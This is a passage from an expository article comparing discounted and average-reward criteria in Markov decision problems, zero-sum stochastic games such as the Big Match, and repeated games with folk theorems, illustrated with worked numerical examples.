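Khlopin gives a condition under which the discounted and average limits agree, both for one player and for two players with opposed interests. If the optimal values converge at the same rate from every starting state under one criterion, they also do so under the other, and the limits are equal. The player who chooses k needs infinitely many states to keep count of the stages. With finitely many states and actions, the two limits agree, even in two-player zero-sum games.

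### One decision-maker and Blackwell optimality

The connection is even closer for a single player in a finite problem, where a strategy is usually called a policy. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some stationary policy is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. Such a policy, now called Blackwell optimal, chooses a single action in each state rather than randomising.

The proof is short, and both Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set it out:

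1. For each γ, some non-random stationary policy is optimal, and there are only finitely many such policies.
2. The score of each one is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, because it solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are linear in γ.
3. The difference between two such scores is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either always 0 or equal to 0 at only finitely many values of γ.
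4. Above the last of these crossing points, the ranking of the policies never changes. A policy that is optimal there stays optimal all the way to 1.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the argument also divides the range of γ from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with a stationary policy that is optimal throughout. The same policy can be optimal on several separate intervals. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, even with only two policies, the optimal one can switch at every discount factor in any finite list of even length.

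A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the average reward. Its discounted scores tend to its average reward, g, as γ tends to 1, and no other policy, however complicated, has a higher discounted score when γ is close to 1. By the chain of inequalities for a fixed stream, the lower limit of any other policy's running average is at most the lower limit of its discounted scores, and therefore at most g.

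An average-optimal policy need not be Blackwell optimal, because it can pass up early rewards. Suppose a player can either collect 10 at the first stage, as in stream A of the previous section, or get nothing at that stage, and receives 1 at every later stage either way. Both policies have an average of 1, but their normalised discounted scores are 10 − 9γ and γ. Collecting is better by 10(1 − γ), which shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1, so only collecting is Blackwell optimal.

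The average leaves out temporary gains and losses, which appear when the scores are written in powers of 1 − γ. Collecting gives 1 + 9(1 − γ), and getting nothing gives 1 − (1 − γ). The first term is the average, and the second measures the temporary gain or loss. Average optimality compares only the first term. Bias optimality uses the second to break ties, and further terms give stricter criteria. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, note that in a problem with n states, a policy that is best when the first n terms are compared in order is Blackwell optimal.

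Blackwell's theorem for discounted rewards has no exact counterpart for long finite horizons. In an example from Renault, a player who is patient enough should alternate forever between two states, for rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Over 101 stages, this yields a total of 51, but the player can get 52 by leaving the cycle a few stages before the end. The best time to leave depends on the number of stages, so no single strategy is optimal for all long horizons. The effect of the extra reward of 1 on the average shrinks to zero as the number of stages grows.

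### How close to 1 must γ be?

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number such that, for every discount factor γ above it, all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell optimal. If we knew this number in advance, we could find an average-optimal policy by solving one discounted problem with γ above it.

This can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. In one of their examples, a player chooses among three sequences of rewards, each followed by 0s for ever:

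| Action | Rewards before the 0s | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| a₃ | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 |

All three actions have an average of 0, so all are average-optimal. Action a₁ is optimal up to γ = 1/4, a₂ is better between 1/4 and 1/2, and a₁ is optimal again from 1/2 onwards. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the sum for a₃ is also 1, so someone who solves the problem there might choose a₃, which is not Blackwell optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2.

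Grand-Clément and Petrik also give the first upper bound on this factor that needs no assumptions about how the states are connected. The crossing points are roots of polynomials that also have 1 as a root. If the rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a known denominator, number theory limits how close two different roots can be.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve the bound greatly. They show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. Let n be the number of states, let the rewards be whole numbers between −W and W, and let M be a common denominator of the transition probabilities. Every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal if the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ is below

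1/(4WMⁿ⁻¹B)

where B is the largest binomial coefficient of order n + 1. The bound also covers two-player zero-sum games in which only one player has a choice in each state.

With two states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and transition probabilities in tenths, the 2023 bound requires 1 − γ to be about 4 × 10⁻²³, so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds γ to 1. Under the 2026 bound, any γ above 120/121, or about 0.992, is enough. With ten states, however, the 2026 bound requires an interest rate below about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

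Much of this growth is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem that resembles climbing a ladder. In terms of rewards, with W = 1, a player at the bottom can stay there for a reward of 0 per stage or attempt the climb for a reward of −1. Each step up succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the player back to the bottom. The top is absorbing and gives a reward of 1 per stage.

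With three steps and M = 10, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,000, and climbing is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.999. Below that, the discounted-optimal policy is to stay at the bottom for an average reward of 0, even though a player who keeps trying eventually reaches the top and has an average reward of 1. With n states, the interest rate must be below roughly 1/Mⁿ⁻¹, which matches the general bound apart from the factor 4B. It is still an open question whether any problem needs this extra factor as well.

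The condition on γ is much weaker for problems without chance if the aim is only to maximise the average. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result that 1 − γ need only be of order 1/(Wn³). A rough calculation explains the cube. Every stationary policy ends in a cycle of at most n states, so averages are fractions with denominators of at most n, and two different averages differ by at least 1/n². The rewards before the cycle, and the order of rewards within it, change the normalised score by an amount of order (1 − γ)nW. This is too small to reverse the ranking once 1 − γ is well below 1/(Wn³).

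Blackwell optimality can still require far more patience in these problems, because it also distinguishes between policies with equal averages. Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic problems in which the necessary interest rate falls faster than any power of 1/n.

A player who will accept an average within ε of the best needs less patience. Gaubert and colleagues cite work on problems in which the player can get from any state to any other, apart from states that play leaves for good under every policy. In these problems, it is enough for 1 − γ to be at most ε/H, where H is the diameter, the largest expected number of stages needed to get from one state to another. As in the two-state chain, the required patience depends on how long it takes to move between states.

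In practice, γ can also be too close to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that computation with limited precision may then find a policy that is optimal for the average but not Blackwell optimal. In the example with a first-stage reward of 10, the two normalised scores differ by 1 when γ = 0.9, but by only 10⁻¹¹ when 1 − γ = 10⁻¹². A program that computes the scores to an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ cannot determine which policy is better in the second case.

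## In a two-player zero-sum game, do the two criteria give the same value?

In a zero-sum game, we need to track only player 1's reward, which player 1 tries to maximise and player 2 tries to minimise. If the game has finitely many states and actions and both players see the state, the discounted value converges to the average-reward value as γ approaches 1.

The strategies can still differ sharply. Every discounted game has optimal stationary strategies, but near-optimal play for the average reward may have to depend on past rewards. The values may also no longer agree if the players have infinitely many actions or cannot see the state.

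### Shapley's equation

In a matrix game, player 1 chooses a row while player 2 chooses a column, and the entry where they meet is player 1's payoff. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a value if the players can randomise. An example in Renault's *Limit value in stochastic games* (2021) has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). If player 1 chooses the top row with probability 2/5, the expected payoff is 1/5 against either column. Player 2 can keep the expected payoff at 1/5 by choosing the left column with probability 2/5, so the value is 1/5.

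Shapley reduced a discounted stochastic game to one matrix game for each state. Let v(s) be the normalised discounted value when play starts in state s, and let a and b be the actions of players 1 and 2. Shapley's equation is

v(s) = val[(1 − γ) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and val is the value of the matrix game with a row for each a and a column for each b. Each entry has the same form as the recursion for fixed strategies.

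As with that recursion, there is only one solution for γ below 1, because each step multiplies the difference between two solutions by at most γ. This bound still holds after taking the value of a matrix. If every entry changes by at most d, each player can keep the old strategy and do at most d worse than before, so the value also changes by at most d.

The same argument shows that a solution exists and how to find it. We start with any guess for the values, substitute it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999.

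The equation also yields optimal stationary strategies. Suppose player 1 uses an optimal lottery for each state's matrix. Then, whatever player 2 does, the expected value of (1 − γ)r + γv(s′) is at least v(s). Applying this inequality T times shows that the expected discounted reward from the first T stages, plus γᵀ times the expected value of the state that follows, is at least v(s₁). The last term vanishes as T grows, so player 1 guarantees v(s₁). Player 2 can hold player 1 to v(s₁) in the same way, so neither player needs to remember the past to play optimally.

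### The Big Match

In 1957 Gillette introduced a game, now known as the Big Match, in which this kind of strategy fails under the average reward. At each stage player 1 continues or stops, while player 2 chooses Left or Right. Once player 1 stops, the reward never changes.

| Player 1's action | Against Left | Against Right |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | reward 1, play goes on | reward 0, play goes on |
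| Stop | reward 0 forever | reward 1 forever |

Player 1 wants to continue against Left and stop against Right. If v is the discounted value before anyone has stopped, the matrix in Shapley's equation has the rows (1 − γ + γv, γv) for continuing and (0, 1) for stopping. The solution is v = 1/2 for every γ. Player 2 guarantees this value by choosing Left or Right with equal probability at every stage, which gives 1/2 against both rows.

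If player 1 stops with probability p, the expected score is (1 − p)(1 − γ/2) against Left and (1 − p)γ/2 + p against Right. The two are equal when

p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

and both are then 1/2. The stopping probability is about 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. It tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the limit of these optimal strategies is never to stop. Under the average reward, this guarantees only 0, because player 2 can always choose Right.

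No other stationary strategy does better. If player 1 stops with any fixed positive probability, player 2 can always choose Left, so player 1 collects 1s for a while but eventually stops against Left, and the average is 0. A similar problem arises under discounting if player 1 uses the wrong γ. The optimal strategy for γ = 0.9 guarantees only 1/11 when the discount factor is 0.99, because player 1 then stops too early against Left.

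Letting the stopping probability depend on the stage number does not help either. If player 2 knows these probabilities, player 2 can find a stage after which player 1's remaining chance of ever stopping is below ε, then play Left up to that stage and Right from then on. Player 1 gets an average of 0 by stopping early or never stopping. Only a late stop gives an average of 1, and its probability is below ε. Thuijsman recounts that for many years it was unclear whether the Big Match had a value under the average reward.

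### How Blackwell and Ferguson secured nearly 1/2

Blackwell and Ferguson settled the question in 1968 with a strategy that depends on player 2's past choices. Renault gives a version with a short proof. Player 1 picks a whole number M at the start and keeps a score N, which begins at M, rises by 1 whenever player 2 plays Left and falls by 1 whenever player 2 plays Right. At each stage, player 1 stops with probability

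1/(N + 1)²

Player 1 becomes less likely to stop when player 2 often plays Left, because player 1 is then earning well, and more likely to stop when player 2 often plays Right, because player 1 is then earning little. Player 2 can therefore no longer wait until player 1 has almost given up stopping and then switch to Right, since each Right lowers the score and makes player 1 more likely to stop, with certainty at N = 0.

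To see why the rule works, give player 1 a provisional payoff of 1/2 at every stage before stopping, and the actual reward afterwards. Let w(N) = N/(2(N + 1)). If player 2 plays Left, the score rises to N + 1 unless player 1 stops and gets 0. If player 2 plays Right, it falls to N − 1 unless player 1 stops and gets 1. The stopping probability satisfies

w(N) = (1 − 1/(N + 1)²) w(N + 1)

w(N) = 1/(N + 1)² + (1 − 1/(N + 1)²) w(N − 1)

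for N of at least 1. The level w(N) is therefore the same on average after either choice by player 2. Since 1/2 is always above w(N), working backwards from any stage shows that the expected provisional payoff there is at least w(M).

The actual rewards before stopping can fall short of the provisional ones, but not by much. Because the score never drops below 0 while play continues, Rights can outnumber Lefts by at most M. The total shortfall is at most M/2, however long play lasts. Player 1's expected average over the first T stages is therefore at least

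M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T)

With M = 9, player 1's guarantee is 0.4455 over 1,000 stages and approaches 0.45 as T grows. With M = 99, it is also 0.4455 over 1,000 stages, but it rises to 0.490 over 10,000 and approaches 0.495. A larger M brings the limit closer to 1/2, but the guarantee takes more stages to approach that limit.

A discounted score is a weighted average of T-stage averages, so averaging the bound with the same weights gives a discounted guarantee of M/(2(M + 1)) − M(1 − γ)/2. With M = 9, this is 0.405 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4455 at γ = 0.999. Player 1 does not need to know the exact value of γ to use the strategy, only that it is close enough to 1.

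Thuijsman describes another rule of this type, in which player 1 stops with probability ε²(1 − ε)ᵏ, where k is the number of Lefts minus the number of Rights so far, or 0 if that is negative. Kohlberg extended the result in 1974 to all absorbing games, which are games where all states but one are absorbing.

### Why the discounted values converge

The Big Match is unusual in having the same value at every γ. The discounted value and the optimal strategies generally change with γ, so the convergence results for fixed strategies are not enough to show whether the two criteria give the same value. With a single player, only finitely many policies matter and each policy's score is a ratio of polynomials in γ, but with two players the best lotteries can vary continuously with γ.

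Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the values still converge. For γ close enough to 1, the value from each state has the form

v = c₀ + c₁(1 − γ)^(1/K) + c₂(1 − γ)^(2/K) + …

for some whole number K. Mathematicians call this a Puiseux series, a power series that allows fractional exponents. As γ approaches 1, every term except c₀ vanishes, so c₀ is the limit.

The proof relies on describing optimal play by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The probabilities in each lottery must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Player 1's lottery must give at least v(s) against each of player 2's actions, and player 2's lottery must hold player 1 to at most v(s) for each of player 1's actions. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, one can eliminate the lotteries and keep only polynomial conditions on γ and the values. A bounded function that satisfies such conditions has a Puiseux series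 near γ = 1, so it cannot keep oscillating the way the discounted score of the doubling stream does.

Thuijsman's survey includes a game that needs square roots. Only absorbing states give nonzero rewards, which makes it a recursive game in Everett's sense. There are two other states, and the players' actions lead to the following destinations:

| Current state | Top, Left | Top, Right | Bottom, Left | Bottom, Right |
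|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 1 | absorbing, pays 1 | absorbing, pays 1 | state 2 |
| 2 | state 1 | absorbing, pays −1 | absorbing, pays −1 | state 2 |

By symmetry, if v is the value in state 1, the value in state 2 is −v. Shapley's equation for state 1 becomes v = γ(1 + v²)/2, and its solution between 0 and 1 is

v = (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ

Player 1's optimal probability of playing Bottom in state 1 is (1 − v)/2.

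| γ | Value in state 1 | Probability of Bottom in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.627 | 0.187 |
| 0.99 | 0.868 | 0.066 |
| 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.022 |
| 0.9999 | 0.986 | 0.007 |
| limit as γ → 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap between the value and 1 is roughly √(2(1 − γ)), so 1 − γ must shrink by a factor of 100 for the gap to shrink by a factor of 10. The square root comes from player 1's trade-off between delay and risk. If player 1 rarely plays Bottom, player 2 can delay the reward of 1 for a long time by playing Left. If player 1 plays Bottom more often, player 2 is more likely to move the game to state 2 by playing Right.

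The average value in state 1 is also 1, but again the limit of the optimal strategies does not achieve it. If player 1 never plays Bottom, player 2 can play Left forever and hold the average to 0. Player 1 can guarantee an average of at least 1 − 2ε by playing Bottom with a small fixed probability ε in state 1 and always playing Top in state 2. This game therefore has near-optimal stationary strategies for the average, unlike the Big Match.

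The Puiseux series shows that a limit exists but does not give a direct formula for it. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, found one. For each pair of non-random stationary strategies, the discounted score is a ratio A/B of two determinants, with B positive. They build a matrix game whose entry for each pair is A − zB, where z is unknown. The discounted value is the only z for which this game has value 0.

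In the Big Match, after division by a common factor, the matrix has the rows ((1 − γ)(1 − z), −(1 − γ)z) and (−z, 1 − z). Its value is 0 when z = 1/2, as expected. To find the limit value in a game with n states, one divides the value of the matrix by (1 − γ)ⁿ and lets γ approach 1. The result is positive for every z below the limit value and negative for every z above it. The matrix can be very large, with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns for ten states and two actions per player.

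Bewley and Kohlberg also proved that the values of the T-stage games converge to the same limit. These values need not have a Puiseux series. Renault cites Bewley and Kohlberg's example of a game whose T-stage value behaves like (ln T)/T for large T.

### The uniform value

The limit of the discounted values approximates the value of the game when γ is known and close to 1, but convergence alone does not give players a strategy if they know only that γ is high. A number v is the uniform value if, for every ε above 0, each player has a single strategy that guarantees v to within ε at every γ close enough to 1 and in every sufficiently long T-stage game.

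Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a uniform value, which equals the limit of its discounted values. The strategies they constructed are also near-optimal for the average reward, even when player 1 maximises the expected lower limit of the running mean and player 2 minimises the expected upper limit.

The main idea is to play as if the discount rate λ = 1 − γ depended on past rewards. In the version that Renault presents, all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and player 1 keeps a running balance. At each stage, player 1

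1. chooses a discount rate from the balance, with a lower rate for a higher balance
2. plays an optimal lottery for the current state at that rate
3. adds the reward to the balance, subtracts the discounted value of the new state at that rate, and adds a small bonus of 4ε, but never lets the balance fall below its starting level.

Player 1 becomes more patient when good rewards raise the balance and puts more weight on the present when poor rewards lower it.

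The game could drift into states that are worse for player 1, or the rewards could stay below the value of the states that player 1 visits. Shapley's equation limits the drift. At a fixed rate λ, the expected value of λr + (1 − λ)v(s′) is at least v(s), so if the expected reward is below v(s), the expected value of the next state must be above v(s).

Changing λ between stages could invalidate this argument, because the values depend on λ. The Puiseux series prevents this by limiting how fast the values change with λ. Renault's version changes λ by a fraction of at most ε/6 per stage, which alters the value of a state by at most ελ. The bonus more than offsets this change, so the expected value of the state at any stage is at most 2ε below the limit value from the starting state.

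Because the balance never drops below its starting level, total rewards can fall short of the total value of the states visited by little more than 4ε per stage, except when player 1 has to top up the balance. The expected number of stages at the lowest balance is at most 1/(ελ₁), where λ₁ is the starting rate, however long the game lasts, so their effect on the average vanishes as T grows. For large T, player 1's expected average reward is within 8ε of the limit value, whatever player 2 does.

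The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy fits this pattern. In the Big Match, a stopping probability of 1/(N + 1)² is optimal for a discount rate of 1/(N(N + 2)) when N is at least 1. At N = 9, player 1 stops with probability 1/100, as a player with γ = 98/99 would. Each Left raises the imagined discount factor, and each Right lowers it.

This also explains why the players' information matters more under the average criterion. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that observing past actions does not affect the value of a discounted game, whereas the uniform value relies on players observing the rewards.

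### How much memory does near-optimal play need?

A player who follows the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy must remember the score N, which can take about as many values as there have been stages. The Mertens–Neyman strategy requires a similar amount of memory. According to Hansen and colleagues, near-optimal stationary strategies, which require no memory of past play, exist for the average reward when only one player has a choice in each state, and in irreducible games, where play can get from any state to any other under every pair of stationary strategies.

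For all other finite games, Hansen and colleagues reduce the number of memory states from order n to order log n over the first n stages. A memory state is one of the distinct records a player may have to keep. They replace the exact balance with a counter whose values form a geometric sequence. At each stage the counter moves up or down one step with a small probability, chosen so that its expected change matches the exact update.

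The ratio between successive counter values is 1 + ε/9. With ε = 0.1, about 1,250 values cover a range from one to a million, whereas an exact count would need a million. The player also needs no clock, because neither the updates nor the action choices depend on the stage number. This saving in memory requires random updates. In the Big Match, a player who updates memory deterministically and without a clock needs a number of memory states proportional to n to guarantee anything above 0 in arbitrarily long games.

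How much memory is enough also depends on whether the opponent can see it.

| Memory available to the player | What it achieves for the average |
|---|---|
| One state, with a clock | guarantees nothing above 0 for player 1 in the Big Match |
| Finitely many states, visible to the opponent | guarantees nothing above 0 for player 1 in the Big Match, even with a clock |
| Finitely many states, hidden from the opponent, with a clock | near-optimal in the Big Match and other absorbing games |
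| Order log n states, visible to the opponent | near-optimal in every finite game |

It is still an open question whether finitely many hidden memory states are enough in every finite game.

### Infinitely many actions

The proof that discounted values converge relies on a finite list of polynomial conditions, which may not exist when there are infinitely many actions. In *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and No Asymptotic Value*, Vigeral (2013) constructs a game with four states in which each player chooses a number from a closed interval. The rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with these numbers, and every discounted game has a value. Yet the discounted values do not converge as γ approaches 1, and neither do the T-stage values as T grows.

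Vigeral starts from a finite game in which two states pay 1 and −1 and the players can stay or quit. If exactly one player quits, play moves to the other of these two states. If both quit, play enters an absorbing state with the current reward, with probability p₊ from the state that pays 1 and p₋ from the state that pays −1. The discounted values tend to

(√p₊ − √p₋)/(√p₊ + √p₋)

This is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1/3 if p₊ is four times p₋. Optimal players quit less often as γ rises. With infinitely many actions, the ratio of p₊ to p₋ can depend on the players' actions and keep oscillating as those actions approach 0. The value then oscillates too.

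A simpler game from Renault has the same effect. It has one state with reward 0, which player 1 controls, and another with reward 1, which player 2 controls. In the first state, player 1 chooses a number α, then with probability α moves to the other state and with probability α² gets stuck at reward 0 forever. In the second, player 2 likewise chooses β, then with probability β moves to the first state and with probability β² gets stuck at reward 1 forever.

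A smaller α means a longer wait, but a larger α means a higher risk of getting stuck. With λ = 1 − γ, the loss from waiting is about λ/α and the loss from the risk is about α. The total is smallest at α = √λ, where it is 2√λ. Player 2 faces the same problem and can choose any number from 0 to 1/2, but player 1 can choose only powers of 1/4. When √λ is a power of 1/4, both players can choose their best number, and the values tend to 1/2. When √λ is half a power of 1/4, player 1's nearest choices are half and twice the best number. Either choice gives player 1 a loss of 2.5√λ instead of 2√λ, and the values tend to 2/(2 + 2.5) = 4/9.

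The value therefore alternates between about 1/2 and about 4/9 as 1 − γ falls through 1/256, 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and so on, which means no single number can be the value for all sufficiently patient players.

### States that the players cannot see

The same kind of oscillation can occur with finitely many states and actions if the players do not observe the state. *Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) gives an example with seven states, two actions for each player and two public signals. Both players see the same signals and each other's actions, so neither has private information. They can tell what the current reward is and are uncertain only about whether it is safe to quit.

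Player 1 controls play while the reward is 0, and player 2 controls play while it is 1. The player in control can quit to move play to the other side, but if the hidden state is dangerous, quitting fixes the current reward forever. The player can also continue and wait for a signal. A good signal, with probability 1/2, makes danger less likely. A bad signal makes danger certain again, and the player has to start over.

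For player 1, n good signals in a row reduce the probability of danger to 1/2ⁿ. For player 2, the probability falls only after every second good signal, to 1/4, 1/16 and so on. Reducing this probability to 1/2ⁿ takes on the order of 2ⁿ stages, so the players again weigh delay against risk. The best level of risk is close to √(2(1 − γ)).

When 1 − γ is 1/32, 1/512, 1/8,192 and so on, this level is a power of 1/4 that both players can reach, and the discounted values tend to 1/2. When 1 − γ is 1/128, 1/2,048 and so on, player 1 can still reach the best level, but player 2 misses it by a factor of 2, and the values tend to 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9.

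Ziliotto's example disproved a conjecture by Mertens that the discounted and T-stage values converge to the same limit in every finite zero-sum game, even when players have only partial information. Ziliotto also constructs a variant in which the T-stage values do not converge either. Renault describes a six-state game, from joint work with Ziliotto, in which the discounted values keep oscillating over a much wider range, between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

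Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem requires finitely many states, so it does not apply to these games. The players must act on their belief, the probabilities they assign to the possible states. One can treat the belief as the state of a new game that both players observe, but that game has infinitely many states. Having two opposed players also matters, because Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved that the uniform value always exists with one player and a hidden state. However, no algorithm can approximate that value in every such problem.

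*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uniform value exists if the effect of the players' initial belief on their later beliefs fades over time. The condition, named after a similar one for Markov chains, requires that for every ε > 0 there are a number of stages m and a probability δ > 0 with the following property. For each pair of strategies there is a fixed belief such that, from any initial belief, the players' belief after m stages is within ε of it with probability at least δ.

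Ziliotto's game violates this condition because it has two absorbing states. Players who start certain that they are in one of them remain certain forever, so their beliefs never approach those of players who start certain that they are in the other. The condition holds if every combination of next state and signal has positive probability, whatever the current state and actions.

The proof replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid and compares play in the original game and the resulting finite game. Beliefs in the two games repeatedly come close together, so the average rewards stay close. The finite game has a uniform value by the Mertens–Neyman theorem, and finer grids bring it closer to the uniform value of the original game, which is the same for every initial belief.

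If m and δ can be computed for each ε, the proof also gives an algorithm that approximates the uniform value to any accuracy. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute it exactly in all these games. They also show that a weaker condition on how beliefs stop depending on the past does not guarantee a uniform value, by adapting Ziliotto's example into a game that satisfies the condition but has no uniform value.

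## How do equilibria differ when the same one-shot game is simply repeated?

A zero-sum game with only one state has the same value under both criteria, because each player can play an optimal lottery for the one-shot game at every stage. When the players' interests are only partly opposed, repetition can create many new equilibria, and a strategy profile can be an exact equilibrium under the average criterion without being one at any discount factor below 1. The equilibrium payoffs differ less between the criteria than the profiles do. In most games they are nearly the same when players are patient, but there are exceptions with three or more players, and even with two players if they cannot see each other's actions.

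### Punishments in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, and each player's minmax level is 1.

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, after which both defect forever. A player who deviates gets 5 once and 1 at every later stage, for a normalised score of 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ. Cooperating scores 3, so these strategies form an equilibrium if γ is at least 1/2. No punishment can be harsher, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per stage. Therefore, when γ is below 1/2, no equilibrium has both players cooperating at every stage.

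Less patient players can still take turns, with one cooperating and the other defecting at each stage. A player who is about to get 0 scores 5γ/(1 + γ) by continuing and 1 by defecting forever, so they can sustain this in equilibrium if γ is at least 1/4. *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1986) studies a version in which mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3. In that version, players can cooperate in equilibrium only if γ is at least 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the equilibrium payoffs fill a two-dimensional area, though a smaller one than patient players can reach.

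Now suppose that a defection leads to only one stage of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. A deviator gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, gaining 2 now and losing 2 at the next stage, so the discounted sum rises by 2 − 2γ. This is positive for every γ below 1, so the profile is never an equilibrium under the discounted criterion.

A player who defects in every cycle alternates between 5 and 1. The gain in normalised score over cooperating is

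(5 + γ)/(1 + γ) − 3 = (2 − 2γ)/(1 + γ)

No other deviation gains more. The gain is 0.105 at γ = 0.9, 0.010 at γ = 0.99 and 0 at γ = 1, where the profile is an exact equilibrium. For any ε between 0 and 2, the profile is an ε-equilibrium when γ is at least (2 − ε)/(2 + ε). Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, notes more generally that an exact equilibrium of the undiscounted game corresponds to an ε-equilibrium of the discounted game.

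One extra stage of punishment removes the problem. If punishment lasts k stages, a deviator gains 2 and then loses 2 at each of those stages, so the profile is an equilibrium if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ is at least 1.

| Stages of mutual defection after a deviation | Discount factors at which cooperation is an exact equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | γ = 1 only |
| 2 | γ ≥ 0.618 |
| 3 | γ ≥ 0.544 |
| all later stages | γ ≥ 0.5 |

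Some equilibria under the average are much further from being equilibria under discounting. Suppose player 1 cooperates for the first million stages while player 2 defects, and nothing player 1 does during those stages affects later play. After that, both cooperate under the threat of permanent defection. Player 1 gets 0 in each of the first million stages and could have got 1 by defecting. The average is 3 either way, so player 1 has no reason to deviate at γ = 1.

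Under discounting, player 1 gains 1 − γᴺ by defecting during those stages, where N is one million. The gain is almost 1 at γ = 0.999 and still 0.63 when 1 − γ is 10⁻⁶. It falls below 0.01 only when 1 − γ is about 10⁻⁸ or less.

### Which payoffs can a Nash equilibrium give?

A payoff vector is feasible if it is a weighted average of payoff vectors of the one-shot game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, (2, 2) is feasible because the players can cooperate half the time and defect half the time. Folk theorems describe which feasible vectors are equilibrium payoffs. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the first one in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

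Under the average-reward criterion, the Nash equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible vectors that give every player at least their minmax level. In Sorin's proof in the 1992 survey, the players follow a fixed sequence of actions in which each profile appears with the right frequency. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax level forever. The deviator's total gain is bounded, so its effect on the average goes to zero.

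The same threat works under discounting if every player gets strictly more than their minmax level and γ is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, let the players coordinate through a public lottery, which makes it easy to reach any feasible vector exactly. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, proved that patient players do not need the lottery.

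Sorin (1986) shows that in any N-player game, if γ is at least 1 − 1/N, every feasible payoff vector can be achieved exactly by some strategy profile, though not necessarily by an equilibrium. No lower bound on γ works for every game. For example, suppose each player names one of the N players, and a player gets 1 if everyone names that player and 0 otherwise. If γ is below 1 − 1/N, no strategy profile gives every player 1/N.

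The threat of punishment has no force against a player who already gets only the minmax level. Forges, Mertens and Neyman (1986), in *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting*, showed that the discounted folk theorem can fail for this reason. Sorin gives a simple example with three players, where player 3 has no choices to make:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
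| Bottom | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The payoffs of players 1 and 2 always add up to 1, and each can guarantee 1/2 by choosing either action with equal probability. In any discounted equilibrium, each therefore expects exactly 1/2 from the next stage onwards, whatever happens now. Deviating now cannot lower either player's expected future payoff, so they must play the one-shot equilibrium at every stage. Player 3 gets 1 only at Bottom and Right, which occurs with probability 1/4. The only equilibrium payoff is therefore (1/2, 1/2, 1/4) for every γ below 1.

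The vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is also feasible and gives each player at least the minmax level. Under the average criterion, players 1 and 2 can reach it by alternating between (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left) and threatening to randomise forever after a deviation. Under discounting, player 2 gains (1 − γ)(2 + γ)/(2(1 + γ)) by deviating at the first stage, which is about 0.0075 when γ = 0.99. The profile is again an ε-equilibrium for patient players, but it is never an exact equilibrium under discounting.

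Such cases cannot arise if there are only two players, or if some feasible vector gives every player strictly more than the minmax level. According to Sorin, the discounted Nash payoffs then converge to the full set of feasible vectors at or above the minmax levels. The second condition fails in the example because players 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 1/2.

### Subgame perfection and the cost of punishing

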